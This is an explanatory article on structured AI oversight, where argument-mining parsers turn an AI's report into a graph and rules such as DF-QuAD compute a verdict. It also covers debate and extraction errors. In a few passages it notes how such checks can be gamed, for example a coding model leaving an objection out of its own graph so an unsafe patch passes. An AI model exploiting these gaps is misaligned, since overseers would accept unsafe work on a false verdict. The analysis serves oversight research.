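# Argument mining error in structured AI oversight

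## How an argument graph turns model text into a verdict

Argument mining is a branch of natural language processing that automatically extracts claims, premises and the relations between them from ordinary text. Researchers have mostly applied it to things people write or say, such as student essays, legal documents and political debates, but some now apply it to text that AI systems write. For example, a language model might change a piece of software and write a report several pages long on why the change is safe. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the report. In structured oversight, a program called the parser extracts a graph of the claims in the text and the relations between them, and a formal rule computes the verdict from that graph.

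Structured oversight is one approach to scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. In better-known approaches, such as debate between two models, a judge weighs the arguments directly. A verdict can help a person decide whether to act on an AI system's answer. A developer can also use verdicts to train the model, rewarding it for text that is accepted. Wrong verdicts matter more in training, because the model may learn to produce the kind of text that is wrongly accepted.

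### Why overseers want structure

Part of the appeal is that AI systems produce more text than people can check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology firm supervise an AI agent that operates a web browser. The participants found the agent's written trace of its steps long and repetitive, and they missed errors in it. Ten of twelve completed attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. In another task, the participant believed the log when it listed three items as added to a shopping cart, although only two had been added.

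Better organisation helps somewhat. The same researchers built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A further twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These are small studies. Results are more encouraging when the overseer is a language model. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, arranged evidence about coding agents' behaviour into a graph and gave it to eight models acting as monitors. In most settings the monitors became better at spotting consequential decisions and locating the evidence for them. However, the graph links behaviours to evidence without support or attack relations, and the monitor still makes the judgment, so the result is stronger evidence for structure in general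 than for computed verdicts.

Computing the verdict is also meant to produce a record of exactly how it was reached. Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, point out that nobody can inspect the neural processes behind a colleague's reasoning either, and that society relies on evaluating arguments people can verify. They want to hold AI systems to the same standard, but with a computer verifying the arguments, because human checking would be a bottleneck. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) has a similar aim for certification, where auditors would read formal arguments that link each claim to the underlying facts.

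A language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. A verdict computed from a graph avoids this problem. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a verdict as "faithful, by construction" to the arguments and scores behind it. This guarantee covers the step from graph to verdict. In the paper's system, a language model generates the arguments directly as nodes of the graph, so no prose has to be converted into a graph first. When a parser has to recover the graph from prose, nothing guarantees that the graph is faithful to the prose.

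Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to contest them. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a system turns down because of career breaks. An applicant who can see that reason can answer it with evidence that their employer encouraged the breaks for training. The system must also be able to revise its decision when the objection succeeds. An argument graph suits this well because an objection can target one node or edge, and the rule can then run again.

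### From text to graph

Suppose a coding model writes: "This patch is safe to deploy, because all tests pass. The patch exposes a log file that holds passwords." Turning this text into a verdict takes three steps.

1. **Extract the components.** The parser marks the stretches of text that express a claim or a premise, and each becomes one node. Here there are three: the claim under review, C ("this patch is safe to deploy"), and two reasons, S ("all tests pass") and A ("the patch exposes a log file that holds passwords").
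2. **Extract the relations.** The parser decides which components give a reason for or against which others, and draws a directed edge for each. S supports C, and A attacks C.
3. **Apply a semantics.** A semantics is the formal rule that computes from the graph which claims stand, or how strongly.

Argument mining in the strict sense means identifying components and the relations between them. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) lists another subtask between these two, labelling each component as a premise or a claim, but many semantics don't use that label. *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (2026), a review of 164 studies by Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, distinguishes multi-step designs, which produce intermediate results that a person can inspect, from designs in which one model produces the whole structure directly from raw text.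 Both kinds of design require the same decisions about nodes and edges.

Cakar and Kristensson's system is an example of a multi-step design. A fine-tuned language model extracts the components, then a smaller classifier labels each pair of components as support, attack or neutral. Direction matters, so the classifier considers each pair in both orders. A text with 30 components has 870 ordered pairs, and the number grows roughly with the square of the component count. To limit the number of comparisons, the software can compare only components in nearby sections, on the assumption that the opening argument of a long document rarely bears on the last one. In any multi-step design, early mistakes also affect later steps, so a parser that misses a component cannot draw any of that component's edges.

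### Dung's attack graph

Most semantics descend from a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995 in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. The paper defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. The theory evaluates arguments only by their position in the graph, regardless of their content.

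The central idea is defence. A set E of arguments defends an argument x if, for every argument y that attacks x, some member of E attacks y. Let F(E) be the set of all arguments that E defends. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, meaning the smallest set E for which F(E) = E. On a finite graph it is easy to compute:

- Start with the empty set, which defends only the arguments that nothing attacks. Accept those.
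- Add every argument that the accepted ones defend.
- Repeat until nothing new comes in.

Dung's example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One says that the other's government is blocking negotiations by not recognising the speaker's government (i₁). The other replies that the refusal of recognition is mutual (a). The first answers that the other's government is a terrorist one (i₂), to justify not recognising it. Arguments i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a. Nothing attacks i₂, so it is accepted first, whether or not it is true or fair. It defends i₁ against a, so i₁ is accepted next. The grounded extension is {i₁, i₂}, which excludes a.

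If two arguments attack each other and nothing else bears on either, the grounded extension contains neither. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. Under preferred semantics, the same standoff has two acceptable outcomes, one for each side. The choice of semantics is therefore a policy decision. Grounded semantics is the more cautious option, which makes it attractive for a safety review because a claim caught in an unresolved standoff does not pass.

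For the patch, the grounded semantics accepts A because nothing attacks it, and rejects C because A attacks it. It also accepts S, but this doesn't help C because Dung's graph has no edge for support. Even a hundred passing tests would not change C's status, while a trivial objection that nobody answered would defeat C just as a leaked password would.

### Adding support and strength

Later work added two parts to the set of arguments and the attack relation: a support relation and a function that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The resulting graph is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. The base score is an argument's strength before considering its supporters and attackers. A rule called a gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength, also between 0 and 1.

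DF-QuAD is among the most widely used gradual semantics. Rago, Toni and colleagues proposed it in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (2016) to fix an earlier rule whose scores could jump. Under that rule, an opinion with strong attackers and no supporters might score 0, then rise sharply when someone added one weak supporter. DF-QuAD removes this jump. *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, by Rago, Čyras and Toni, concisely describes its two stages.

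Stage one combines the strengths on each side separately. Two supporters with strengths a and b have a joint strength of

a + b − ab

and a third supporter combines with that result in the same way. Attackers follow the same formula. A side with one member has that member's strength, and an empty side has strength 0. Two supporters at 0.5 make 0.75, and three make 0.875. Each addition closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so extra reasons always help a little but with diminishing returns. One supporter at the full strength of 1 saturates its side, and further supporters then add nothing.

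Stage two adjusts an argument's base score, v₀, according to the joint strength of its supporters, v₊, and the joint strength of its attackers, v₋.

- If v₋ ≥ v₊, the final strength is v₀ − v₀ × (v₋ − v₊).
- If v₊ > v₋, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (v₊ − v₋).

An argument's score moves from its base score towards 1 if the supporting side is stronger and towards 0 if the attacking side is stronger. The difference in strength sets how much of the available distance it moves. If the sides are equal, or the argument has neither supporters nor attackers, it keeps its base score. The calculation starts with the arguments at the edge of the graph, which have neither, and works inwards to the claim. This order isn't possible if the graph contains a loop, and Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, note that the iterative procedure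 for such cases can fail to converge.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) proves that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of a claim's supporter never lowers the claim's strength.

### The patch, worked through

The semantics requires base scores, which the text doesn't supply. Freedman and colleagues fix the claim's score at a neutral 0.5 and train a model to score the reasons. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) also starts each contested proposal at 0.5, and in its examples gives every speaker's argument 0.2. For the patch, suppose the scores are as follows.

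| Component | Text | Relation | Base score | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | This patch is safe to deploy | claim under review | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| S | All tests pass | supports C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A | The patch exposes a log file that holds passwords | attacks C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A moderate score for S is reasonable because code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Sun and colleagues built 500 small code changes that each broke a program's documented behaviour while its existing tests still passed. A gets a higher score because exposed passwords are a serious and specific defect.

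Nothing supports or attacks S or A, so they keep their base scores. Each side of C has one member, which gives v₊ = 0.6 and v₋ = 0.8. The attackers are stronger by 0.2, so

final strength of C = 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4.

Turning a strength into a verdict requires a threshold. *MArgE* (2025) uses the common rule that a claim counts as true if its strength is at least 0.5. The patch claim falls short, so the verdict is rejection. With this threshold and a base score of 0.5, the claim passes exactly when its supporters are jointly at least as strong as its attackers. Freedman and colleagues instead use two thresholds and return "uncertain" for any strength between them. With thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7, say, the patch claim would be uncertain and might go to a human reviewer.

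The developer can now contest the rejection at a specific point. Suppose they show that the build script deletes the log file before release. This adds a new component, D, which has a base score of 0.5 and attacks A. The strength of A drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The support for C now outweighs the attack on it, so C rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 and the verdict changes to acceptance. Kampik and colleagues study a related way to contest a result, in which a program searches for changes to the base scores that would produce a different outcome. In the original graph, raising S from 0.6 to 0.8 would be just enough to change the verdict.

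### How researchers score a parser

This arithmetic assumes that the graph has the right nodes and edges. To measure how often a parser gets them right, researchers compare its output with a gold annotation, a labelling of the same text by people. Bhargava and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which annotators follow detailed guidelines, researchers measure their agreement, and a majority vote or a revision round settles the differences. The resulting labels still depend on judgment. When Cunningham and colleagues had experts in European Union politics label pairs of arguments from parliamentary debates as support, attack or neither, the experts agreed on 76.6% of the pairs.

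Three measures recur in this literature. Precision is the share of the parser's edges that are also in the gold annotation. Recall is the share of the gold edges that the parser found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a parser cannot get a good F1 by drawing edges everywhere or only its single highest-confidence edge. For example, a text's gold annotation might have 8 support edges and 4 attack edges.

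| Relation | Gold edges | Parser's edges | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Attack | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, here 0.50, so the rarer attack class counts as much as the support class. Pooling all twelve gold edges before calculating F1 would give a higher score, 0.58, because most of the edges are support edges. Neither figure shows that the parser missed three of the four attacks. Many studies also include "no relation" as a third class in the average.

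Researchers score components with the same measures, but they must first decide what counts as finding one. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) counts a component as correct only if it exactly matches one in the gold annotation. A parser that picks out the right sentence but includes an extra word gets no credit under that rule, even though the extra word may not affect the verdict.

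Anyone who starts from the same three components, two edges and three base scores will get 0.4 for the patch. But the components and edges are a parser's estimate of what the text argues, and parsers make mistakes. The question is how often those mistakes change the verdict, and whether a model in training could learn to cause them.

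## Oversight designs that depend on extraction, and designs that do not

Several proposals built around argument graphs don't use a parser, so parser errors can't affect them. In some, a language model writes the graph directly. AI safety debate, the best-known relative of structured oversight, usually has no graph. The table sorts the designs by where the graph comes from.

| Source of the graph | What goes in | What comes out | Cost of a wrong graph |
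|---|---|---|---|
| A parser mines it from finished text | A written report and a list of known facts | The claims that stand, and feedback for the writers | False claims stand, or sound ones fall |
| A language model writes it on request | A single claim or decision | A strength and a label | The verdict rests on arguments that may be incomplete or beside the point |
| Software builds it from a debate during training | The debaters' turns | A reward for each debater | The model learns from the error |
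| There is no graph | The debaters' turns | A judge's decision | None, though the judge can misread the text |

### Mining a graph from a finished report

Cakar and Kristensson built their system for risk assessment, which normally takes a panel of human experts a lot of work. Their system uses a team of language-model agents that follow the Structured What-If Technique, a common industrial method for identifying risks. One pair of models assembles a panel of specialists, typically with a limit of five to eight. Each specialist is itself a pair of models, one proposing ideas and the other criticising them. A coordinator reviews each proposed section before it enters the shared document. Another model then rewrites any tables as ordinary prose, because argument mining works best on it.

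The parser runs only after that. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini extracts the claims, and the classifier labels the pairs. The user can also supply a file of facts, which the software mines in the same way and adds to the graph as fact nodes. A fact node can attack a claim in the report, but no claim can attack a fact. This protects the facts from the agents' arguments and makes checking quick, because the software looks for edges in only one direction.

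The simpler way to get a verdict is to list every claim that a fact attacks. The other way is to apply a semantics from bipolar assumption-based argumentation, which is related to Dung's theory but also includes support. Like preferred semantics, this semantics selects large sets of claims that defend themselves. The software can also send the attacked claims and the reasoning that led to them back to the agents and ask for a revision. An extraction error can therefore change the report as well as the verdict on it.

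The demonstration produced a graph with one attack for every twelve supports. That is a low proportion for agents instructed to dissect earlier contributions and disagree where their expertise differed. Either the agents mostly agreed or the classifier missed attacks. To find out which, Cakar and Kristensson ran the same pipeline on the first 2008 debate between Barack Obama and John McCain, and found one attack for every four supports.

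This shows that the classifier's output varies with the kind of document, but not that either ratio is right, because the comparison had no gold annotation of the two documents. If the true ratios were one to six and one to two, and the classifier missed half the attacks in both documents, it would produce exactly the ratios in the demonstration.

The fact-checking test has a similar limitation. The researchers picked statements from the risk report by hand and planted facts that contradicted them. The system drew attack edges from the planted facts, and the attack rate roughly tripled. The researchers treat this rise as validation, but spurious attacks would raise the rate too. They acknowledge choosing the facts to produce more matches than a user's own list would. The demonstration does not measure how often the verdicts were right, so the evidence for the parser's accuracy comes from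 benchmarks of short texts written by people.

A missed attack leaves a contradicted claim standing, and the agents never hear about the problem. A spurious attack can bring down more than the claim it targets, because this semantics requires an acceptable set to contain everything its members support. If a claim falls, the claims that support it fall too, and so do their own supporters. In the patch example, the exposed passwords would bring down "this patch is safe to deploy" and, with it, "all tests pass", even though the tests did pass. Cakar and Kristensson acknowledge that attacks travel extreme distances in graphs with many supports, and they suggest limiting the depth of the search.

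More recent systems also build graphs from text. *GroundWork* (2026) extracts arguments from a collection of documents into a graph that people and language models can both refer to. It records where each component came from, so a reader who doubts a node can check the source. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, consider how to check graphs that teams of language models produce from plain text. They recommend starting with exact algorithms and using language models, debate and human judgment only for questions the algorithms can't settle.

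Their experiment supports that order. A language model acting as reviewer caught nearly all the structural defects, including loops of claims that support one another, but it also wrongly flagged almost one in ten correct graphs. An exact check for loops is faster and makes no such mistakes. However, a graph without loops can still misrepresent the text, which no structural check will detect.

### Asking a model to write the graph

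*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* does not use argument mining. Its three-step method takes a claim, such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", and returns a label of true or false, along with the argument graph the label is based on.

1. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. The prompt lets it decline if it has no convincing argument to offer.
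2. The model states how confident it is that each argument is valid, from 0 to 100%. These figures become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and a strength above 0.5 means "true".

The basic graph has three nodes. A deeper version adds an argument for and an argument against each of the first two arguments, making seven nodes in total. The claim also needs a base score, which can be either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.

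The researchers tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false, adapted from existing question sets. One set covers common misconceptions, one needs several steps of reasoning, and one comes from medical exams. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Some of the accuracies for three-node graphs follow, alongside those for two methods that use no graph. One is chain of thought, in which the model reasons in prose before answering, and the other asks the model how confident it is in the claim.

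| Model and claims | Chain of thought | Confidence alone | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, claim starts at model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, misconceptions | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, multi-step reasoning | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Across all the models and datasets, the better graph variants perform about as well as chain of thought. The researchers argue that the method is worth using because it matches this accuracy and also gives users an explanation they can inspect and contest.

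The two right-hand columns complicate that case. When the claim starts at 0.5, only the arguments can move the verdict, and accuracy is usually lower. When it starts at the model's own estimate, accuracy returns to roughly that of the estimate alone, although Mixtral does notably better on misconceptions. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's initial estimate, which the graph doesn't explain.

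For example, the argument supporting the Kepler claim scored 0.85, the one attacking it scored 0.70, and the claim finished at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, a lead of 0.15 raises the claim's score by only 15% of the distance between its base score and 1, so the claim must have started at about 0.7, which was already above the threshold.

The arguments may not be the model's reasons. The model is prompted to argue both sides whichever way it leans, so the graph shows how the software computed the verdict but not why the model leans that way. For oversight, it also matters who writes the graph. If a second model writes the arguments about whether the patch is safe, the verdict is about the claim and may not depend on the coding model's report at all. If the coding model writes them, it can leave out the log file. S is then the only argument, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the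 patch passes without any parser error.

A reviewer who knows about the log file can add it to the graph. In one of the paper's examples, lowering the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 changes a wrong "false" to a correct "true". But the reviewer has to notice the fallacy first. Spotting a missing argument is harder, because nothing in the graph shows that it is missing.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) extends the approach to decisions with many options. Its system, ArgEval, builds a general graph for each option in advance and adapts it to each case. The researchers tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read four sets of clinical guidelines and listed 179 treatments and treatment categories. The researchers kept nine common options,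 and the model then wrote arguments for and against each one.

Every argument has a condition attached. One argument against surgery, for example, applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of physical functioning. For each new patient, a language model extracts details such as age and tumour location from the notes. The software deletes every argument whose condition isn't met, and DF-QuAD turns the rest into a recommendation score.

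The test used 360 fictional patients, and the researchers derived the correct labels from rules that an oncologist helped to write. Depending on the variant, 44% to 88% of ArgEval's scores matched the labels. When asked directly, the two underlying language models matched 88% and 86%. The measure is generous because its ranges overlap. A score counts as "recommended" from 0.5 upwards, as "not recommended" up to 0.5 and as "maybe" between 0.25 and 0.75, so a score of exactly 0.5 matches all three labels.

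Dejl and colleagues attribute the wide spread to the shared graphs, since a flaw in one of them affects every later patient. A correction, whether right or mistaken, also affects every later patient. Starting from a variant that matched 80% of the labels, they examined one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments above a suitable one. For radiotherapy, they adjusted a few base scores. For surgery, the graph already contained the right objections, but the software had deleted them because the model reading the patient's notes hadn't recognised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. They clarified the descriptions of two of the details to extract, and after both fixes the match across all patients rose to 88%.

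The surgery error is an extraction error, even though no parser looked for arguments in the patient's notes. The model only had to fill in a list of details, a much narrower task than recovering the whole structure of an argument, but its mistake still removed the attackers that mattered.

### Using the graph as a training reward

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use a graph to train a model called DebateGPT. The model plays every party in a debate, and an algorithm called ArgRank scores how well each party did. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the updated model debates itself again. No human judges the debates. Some debates also include statements of fact that belong to no party, which gives the debaters a reason to stay consistent with them.

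ArgRank treats each turn in the debate as one node, so it skips the step of extracting components and concentrates on the edges. It relies on a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The model gives each of the three options a raw score. ArgRank takes the entailment score e and the contradiction score c, and computes the weight of the edge as

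weight = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c))

A weight near 1 means strong support, one near 0 means strong attack, and 0.5 is meant to be neutral. The algorithm then runs PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages, on the resulting graph. A turn ranks highly if other highly ranked turns support it, and each party's score is the average over its turns. Bricman and colleagues preferred this to Dung's semantics, which only accepts or rejects arguments, because a training signal should reflect small improvements.

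The formula ignores the neutral score. Suppose the model scores a pair of statements at 2 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 5 for neutral. Converted to probabilities in the usual way, these scores make the pair about 95% likely to be neutral, but ArgRank gives it a weight of 0.88, which counts as strong support. Many pairs of statements in a debate have little to do with each other, so the formula could add a lot of support that nobody offered.

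The researchers compared ArgRank with human verdicts on 35 short debates, which they had generated with ChatGPT. It agreed with the majority of the human raters 54% of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers encoded the arguments by hand in a formal system called ASPIC+ and applied grounded semantics, the results agreed with the raters 80% of the time. The gap suggests that a better graph would help a great deal, but the graph wasn't the only difference. The method also changed, and the encoders used their own knowledge of the world to decide which side should win when two arguments attacked each other.

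A separate test checked whether the inference models could tell a valid form of inference from a fallacy that resembles it. The researchers measured how often each model scored a valid example above an invalid one, where guessing gives 0.5. The smallest model reached about 0.7 and the largest about 0.48. The researchers then recombined the sentences so that valid arguments could have odd content, such as a guard dog that barks only when there is no intruder. On these examples, all the models scored around chance. Their scores seem to have depended on whether the statements sounded sensible together, which is a poor guide to whether one gives a reason for the other.

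Training had little visible effect. The final version of DebateGPT beat the original in 59% of 64 debates, and 64 fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Bricman later called the preliminary results poor and favoured replacing ArgRank with established argumentation methods on an automatically encoded graph. That change would bring back the parser and make its errors matter more, because training would reward the model for whatever the parser wrongly credited.

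*Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* proposes a different source for the score, intended for much more capable future systems. An AI system would write its argument as a network of small steps, with each conclusion explicitly linked to the steps that rely on it. A scoring function would rate the network, partly using other systems' predictions of whether human reviewers would agree with each step.

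AI systems would also compete to design the scoring function. A good scoring function should make it impossible for arguments with contradictory conclusions to both score highly. This can be tested without knowing the right answer. If a system can build a high-scoring argument that the patch is safe and another that it isn't, the scoring function is unreliable. The explicit links remove the need for a parser, but the score is only as reliable as the predictions of what reviewers would think.

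### Debate, where a judge reads the text

In AI safety debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. The hope is that each debater will expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a training setup in which human judges read the debate, "or some output from it", and decide who is right. The developer then rewards the models accordingly.

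The main experiments follow this pattern. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and questions about images. The judge was a language model that saw the debaters' arguments but not their private reasoning. In the reading tasks, the debaters could also see an article that the judge couldn't, and a tool checked whether their quotations appeared in it. The tool only matched text, so the judge had to assess whether each quotation supported the point it accompanied.

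Earlier studies also had a judge read the arguments. Kenton and colleagues write that the first experiments, with human debaters and human judges, did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Later work got better results with strong human debaters, and then with language models as debaters and either people or models as judges. The judges' verdicts did not depend on an argument parser's accuracy, so parser error does not affect them directly.

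The judge can still be wrong. Debate helped most in the reading tasks, where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. On other tasks, it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues also tested a single AI adviser that chose an answer and argued for it. The adviser was just as likely to convince the judge when its answer was wrong, so rewarding it for convincing the judge would risk reinforcing the adviser's mistakes. When a second debater argued against the chosen answer, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers.

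These experiments tested models without training them on the judge's decisions, so they give only indirect evidence about debate as a training method. A judge's decision also leaves a less detailed record than a computed verdict. If a judge overlooks the log file in the patch example, there is no graph with a missing edge to show where the mistake happened, though the judge may give a clue when explaining the decision.

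Some versions of debate break the argument into explicit parts. The debaters can keep narrowing the dispute to a smaller sub-question until the human judge only has to settle the last one. Buhl and colleagues base their plan on prover-estimator debate, in which one model states the subclaims behind its answer and the other assigns each a probability. The result resembles an argument graph with base scores. The protocol is meant to stop a dishonest model from winning with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either debater to find. The models state the subclaims and probabilities outright, so no parser has to extract them.

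## Extracting the claims

A parser that starts from finished prose has to find the components of the argument before it can connect them. It has to identify which text belongs to the argument and where each component begins and ends. Many parsers also rewrite components so that they make sense on their own, and some add premises that the writer left unstated.

### From sentences to components

Components don't always match sentences. "This patch is safe to deploy, because all tests pass" contains two components. The parser also has to decide which words to leave out. Das, Vaibhav and colleagues (2025) found in *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction* that their parser sometimes included openings such as "I believe that" or "People might argue that", which the human annotators had left outside the component. The difference is usually harmless,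 but words at the edge of a component can change its meaning. If a coding model writes "There is no evidence that the patch leaks passwords" and the component starts after "that", the extracted claim is that the patch leaks passwords.

A lot of text isn't argument. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, by Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, includes an example in which David Hume ends a passage by calling his own argument "entirely decisive". The parser rightly drops that sentence, because Hume's confidence in the argument isn't a reason to accept it. It is harder to classify a sentence like "The patch exposes a log file that holds passwords", which could pass for a description of what the software does because no "but" or "however" marks it as an objection. A parser that leaves it out removes the only objection to the patch.

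Rewriting matters because the program that labels relations may receive only the two components it is comparing. "It also stores them in plain text" is useless as a node until someone works out what "it" and "them" refer to. Rewriting can also change the form of a sentence. In another of Pirozelli and colleagues' examples, the writer asks how beavers, which have no accumulated culture, could be guided to build such complex dams. The parser turns this rhetorical question into a statement that it is unclear how beavers could be guided to do so.

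An argument is often weakest in its unstated premises. "The patch is safe because all tests pass" assumes that the tests would catch any serious problem. If the parser adds that assumption as a node, a reviewer can challenge it directly. One of the textbook arguments holds that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail drop out and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The text doesn't say that the teacher has to do what the board wants, so the parser adds that premise. *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best models have trouble with relations that rest on implicit premises. Writing those premises out may therefore also help the next step.

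However, an added premise is a guess about what the writer had in mind, so the verdict depends partly on words the writer never wrote. The parser can also add the same premise twice, as it did, word for word, for an argument about the causes of the universe. If both copies supported the same claim, DF-QuAD would count them as two reasons.

### Two ways to divide one passage

Suppose the coding model writes: "This patch is safe to deploy, because all tests pass and two engineers reviewed it. However, it exposes a log file that holds passwords." One parser treats "all tests pass and two engineers reviewed it" as a single reason, while another splits it into two.

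Both choices are defensible. The annotation guidelines for *CasiMedicos-Arg* (2024), a collection of annotated medical explanations, tell annotators to divide a long statement that contains several self-contained pieces of evidence, so that each piece can have its own relations. Pirozelli and colleagues' parser has an optional step that does the opposite, merging components that elaborate on the same point. With a base score of 0.5 for the claim, 0.6 for each supporting component and 0.8 for the attack, DF-QuAD gives these results:

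| Segmentation | Supporting components | Joint support | Attack | Strength of the claim | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reason | "all tests pass and two engineers reviewed it" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Rejected |
| Two reasons | "all tests pass"; "two engineers reviewed it" | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.52 | Accepted |

The text is the same in both rows, and neither parser has misread it. The two graphs would agree if the combined reason had a base score of 0.84, but setting that score would require knowing how the semantics adds separate reasons together. The choice of graph also changes the effect of later objections. If a reviewer shows that the tests cover only old code, the objection weakens only the testing reason when the two reasons are separate, but it also weakens the engineers' review when they are combined.

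### The essays and the medical abstracts

Much of the evidence about parsers comes from two collections of text written by people. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) introduced one of them, the Argument Annotated Essays Corpus (AAEC), which contains 402 student essays from an online forum for writing feedback. Annotators marked each essay's overall position as a major claim, then marked the other claims and the premises. Stab and Gurevych arranged each essay's components in a connected tree, where a component can support or attack at most one other. By Das and colleagues' count, the corpus has 6,089 components and 3,832 relations.

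AbstRCT consists of abstracts of randomised controlled trials, medical studies that assign patients to treatments at random. Mayer, Cabrio and Villata (2020), in *Transformer-based Argument Mining for Healthcare Applications*, extended an earlier dataset with 500 newly annotated abstracts, for a total of 4,198 components and 2,601 relations. *Multi-Task Attentive Residual Networks for Argument Mining* (2021) reports 659 abstracts, covering tumours, glaucoma, high blood pressure, hepatitis B and diabetes. About two thirds of the components are evidence, also called premises, and the rest are claims. *Cross-lingual Argument Mining in the Medical Domain* (2023) defines a claim in this corpus as a concluding statement about the study's outcome, and a premise as an observed fact that readers can believe without further evidence.

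Neither corpus is much like a coding model's report. The essays are short and signpost their arguments with plenty of words such as "because" and "therefore". The abstracts are even shorter, and nobody wrote either kind of text to evade a parser.

### Scoring words and scoring whole components

Cakar and Kristensson fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the essays, training it further on annotated examples. The fine-tuned model scored either 94.44 or 86.97 out of 100 on the same test essays, depending only on the unit of scoring.

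The higher figure comes from token scoring. Each token, roughly a word, gets one of four tags, depending on whether it starts, continues or ends a component or lies outside one. The score is the macro F1 over the four tags. The lower figure comes from exact-span scoring, which counts only spans that match exactly.

Suppose the gold component is "all tests pass" and the parser returns "because all tests pass". The tags on "tests" and "pass" are still correct, so token scoring gives partial credit, while exact-span scoring gives none. In a thirty-word component, the same error would leave almost all the tags correct.

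Cakar and Kristensson's detailed results suggest that the gap between the token and exact-span scores comes simply from having to get both ends of a component right. Their model scored 0.919 on the tag that starts a component and 0.946 on the tag that ends one. The product is 0.87, which matches the exact-span score, though this is only a rough check because F1 scores aren't probabilities. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini, which they use in their pipeline, scored almost the same, with 94.08 by token and 86.21 by exact span. Neither measure tests whether the model can tell claims from premises.

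Exact-span scores in this range don't require a very large model. Das and colleagues reached 87.80 on the essays with a much smaller model built for parsing, though it scored only 73.82 on consumers' comments about debt collection. Every component in that collection is a full sentence, so boundaries should be easy to find, and the parser made no boundary errors of the "I believe that" kind. Most of its mistakes in finding components were outright omissions, which are worse for oversight than a stray "because".

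The kind of text makes a large difference in other work too. Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, trained small open models to copy out a text while inserting tags around each claim and premise. Their best token scores were 0.89 on the essays, 0.76 on US presidential debates and 0.56 on informal web comments. These scores also depend on telling claims from premises, so they aren't directly comparable with Cakar and Kristensson's. With prompting alone, the same models generally scored below 0.23, but they had at most eight billion parameters, so this is weak evidence of what a current frontier model could do with a prompt.

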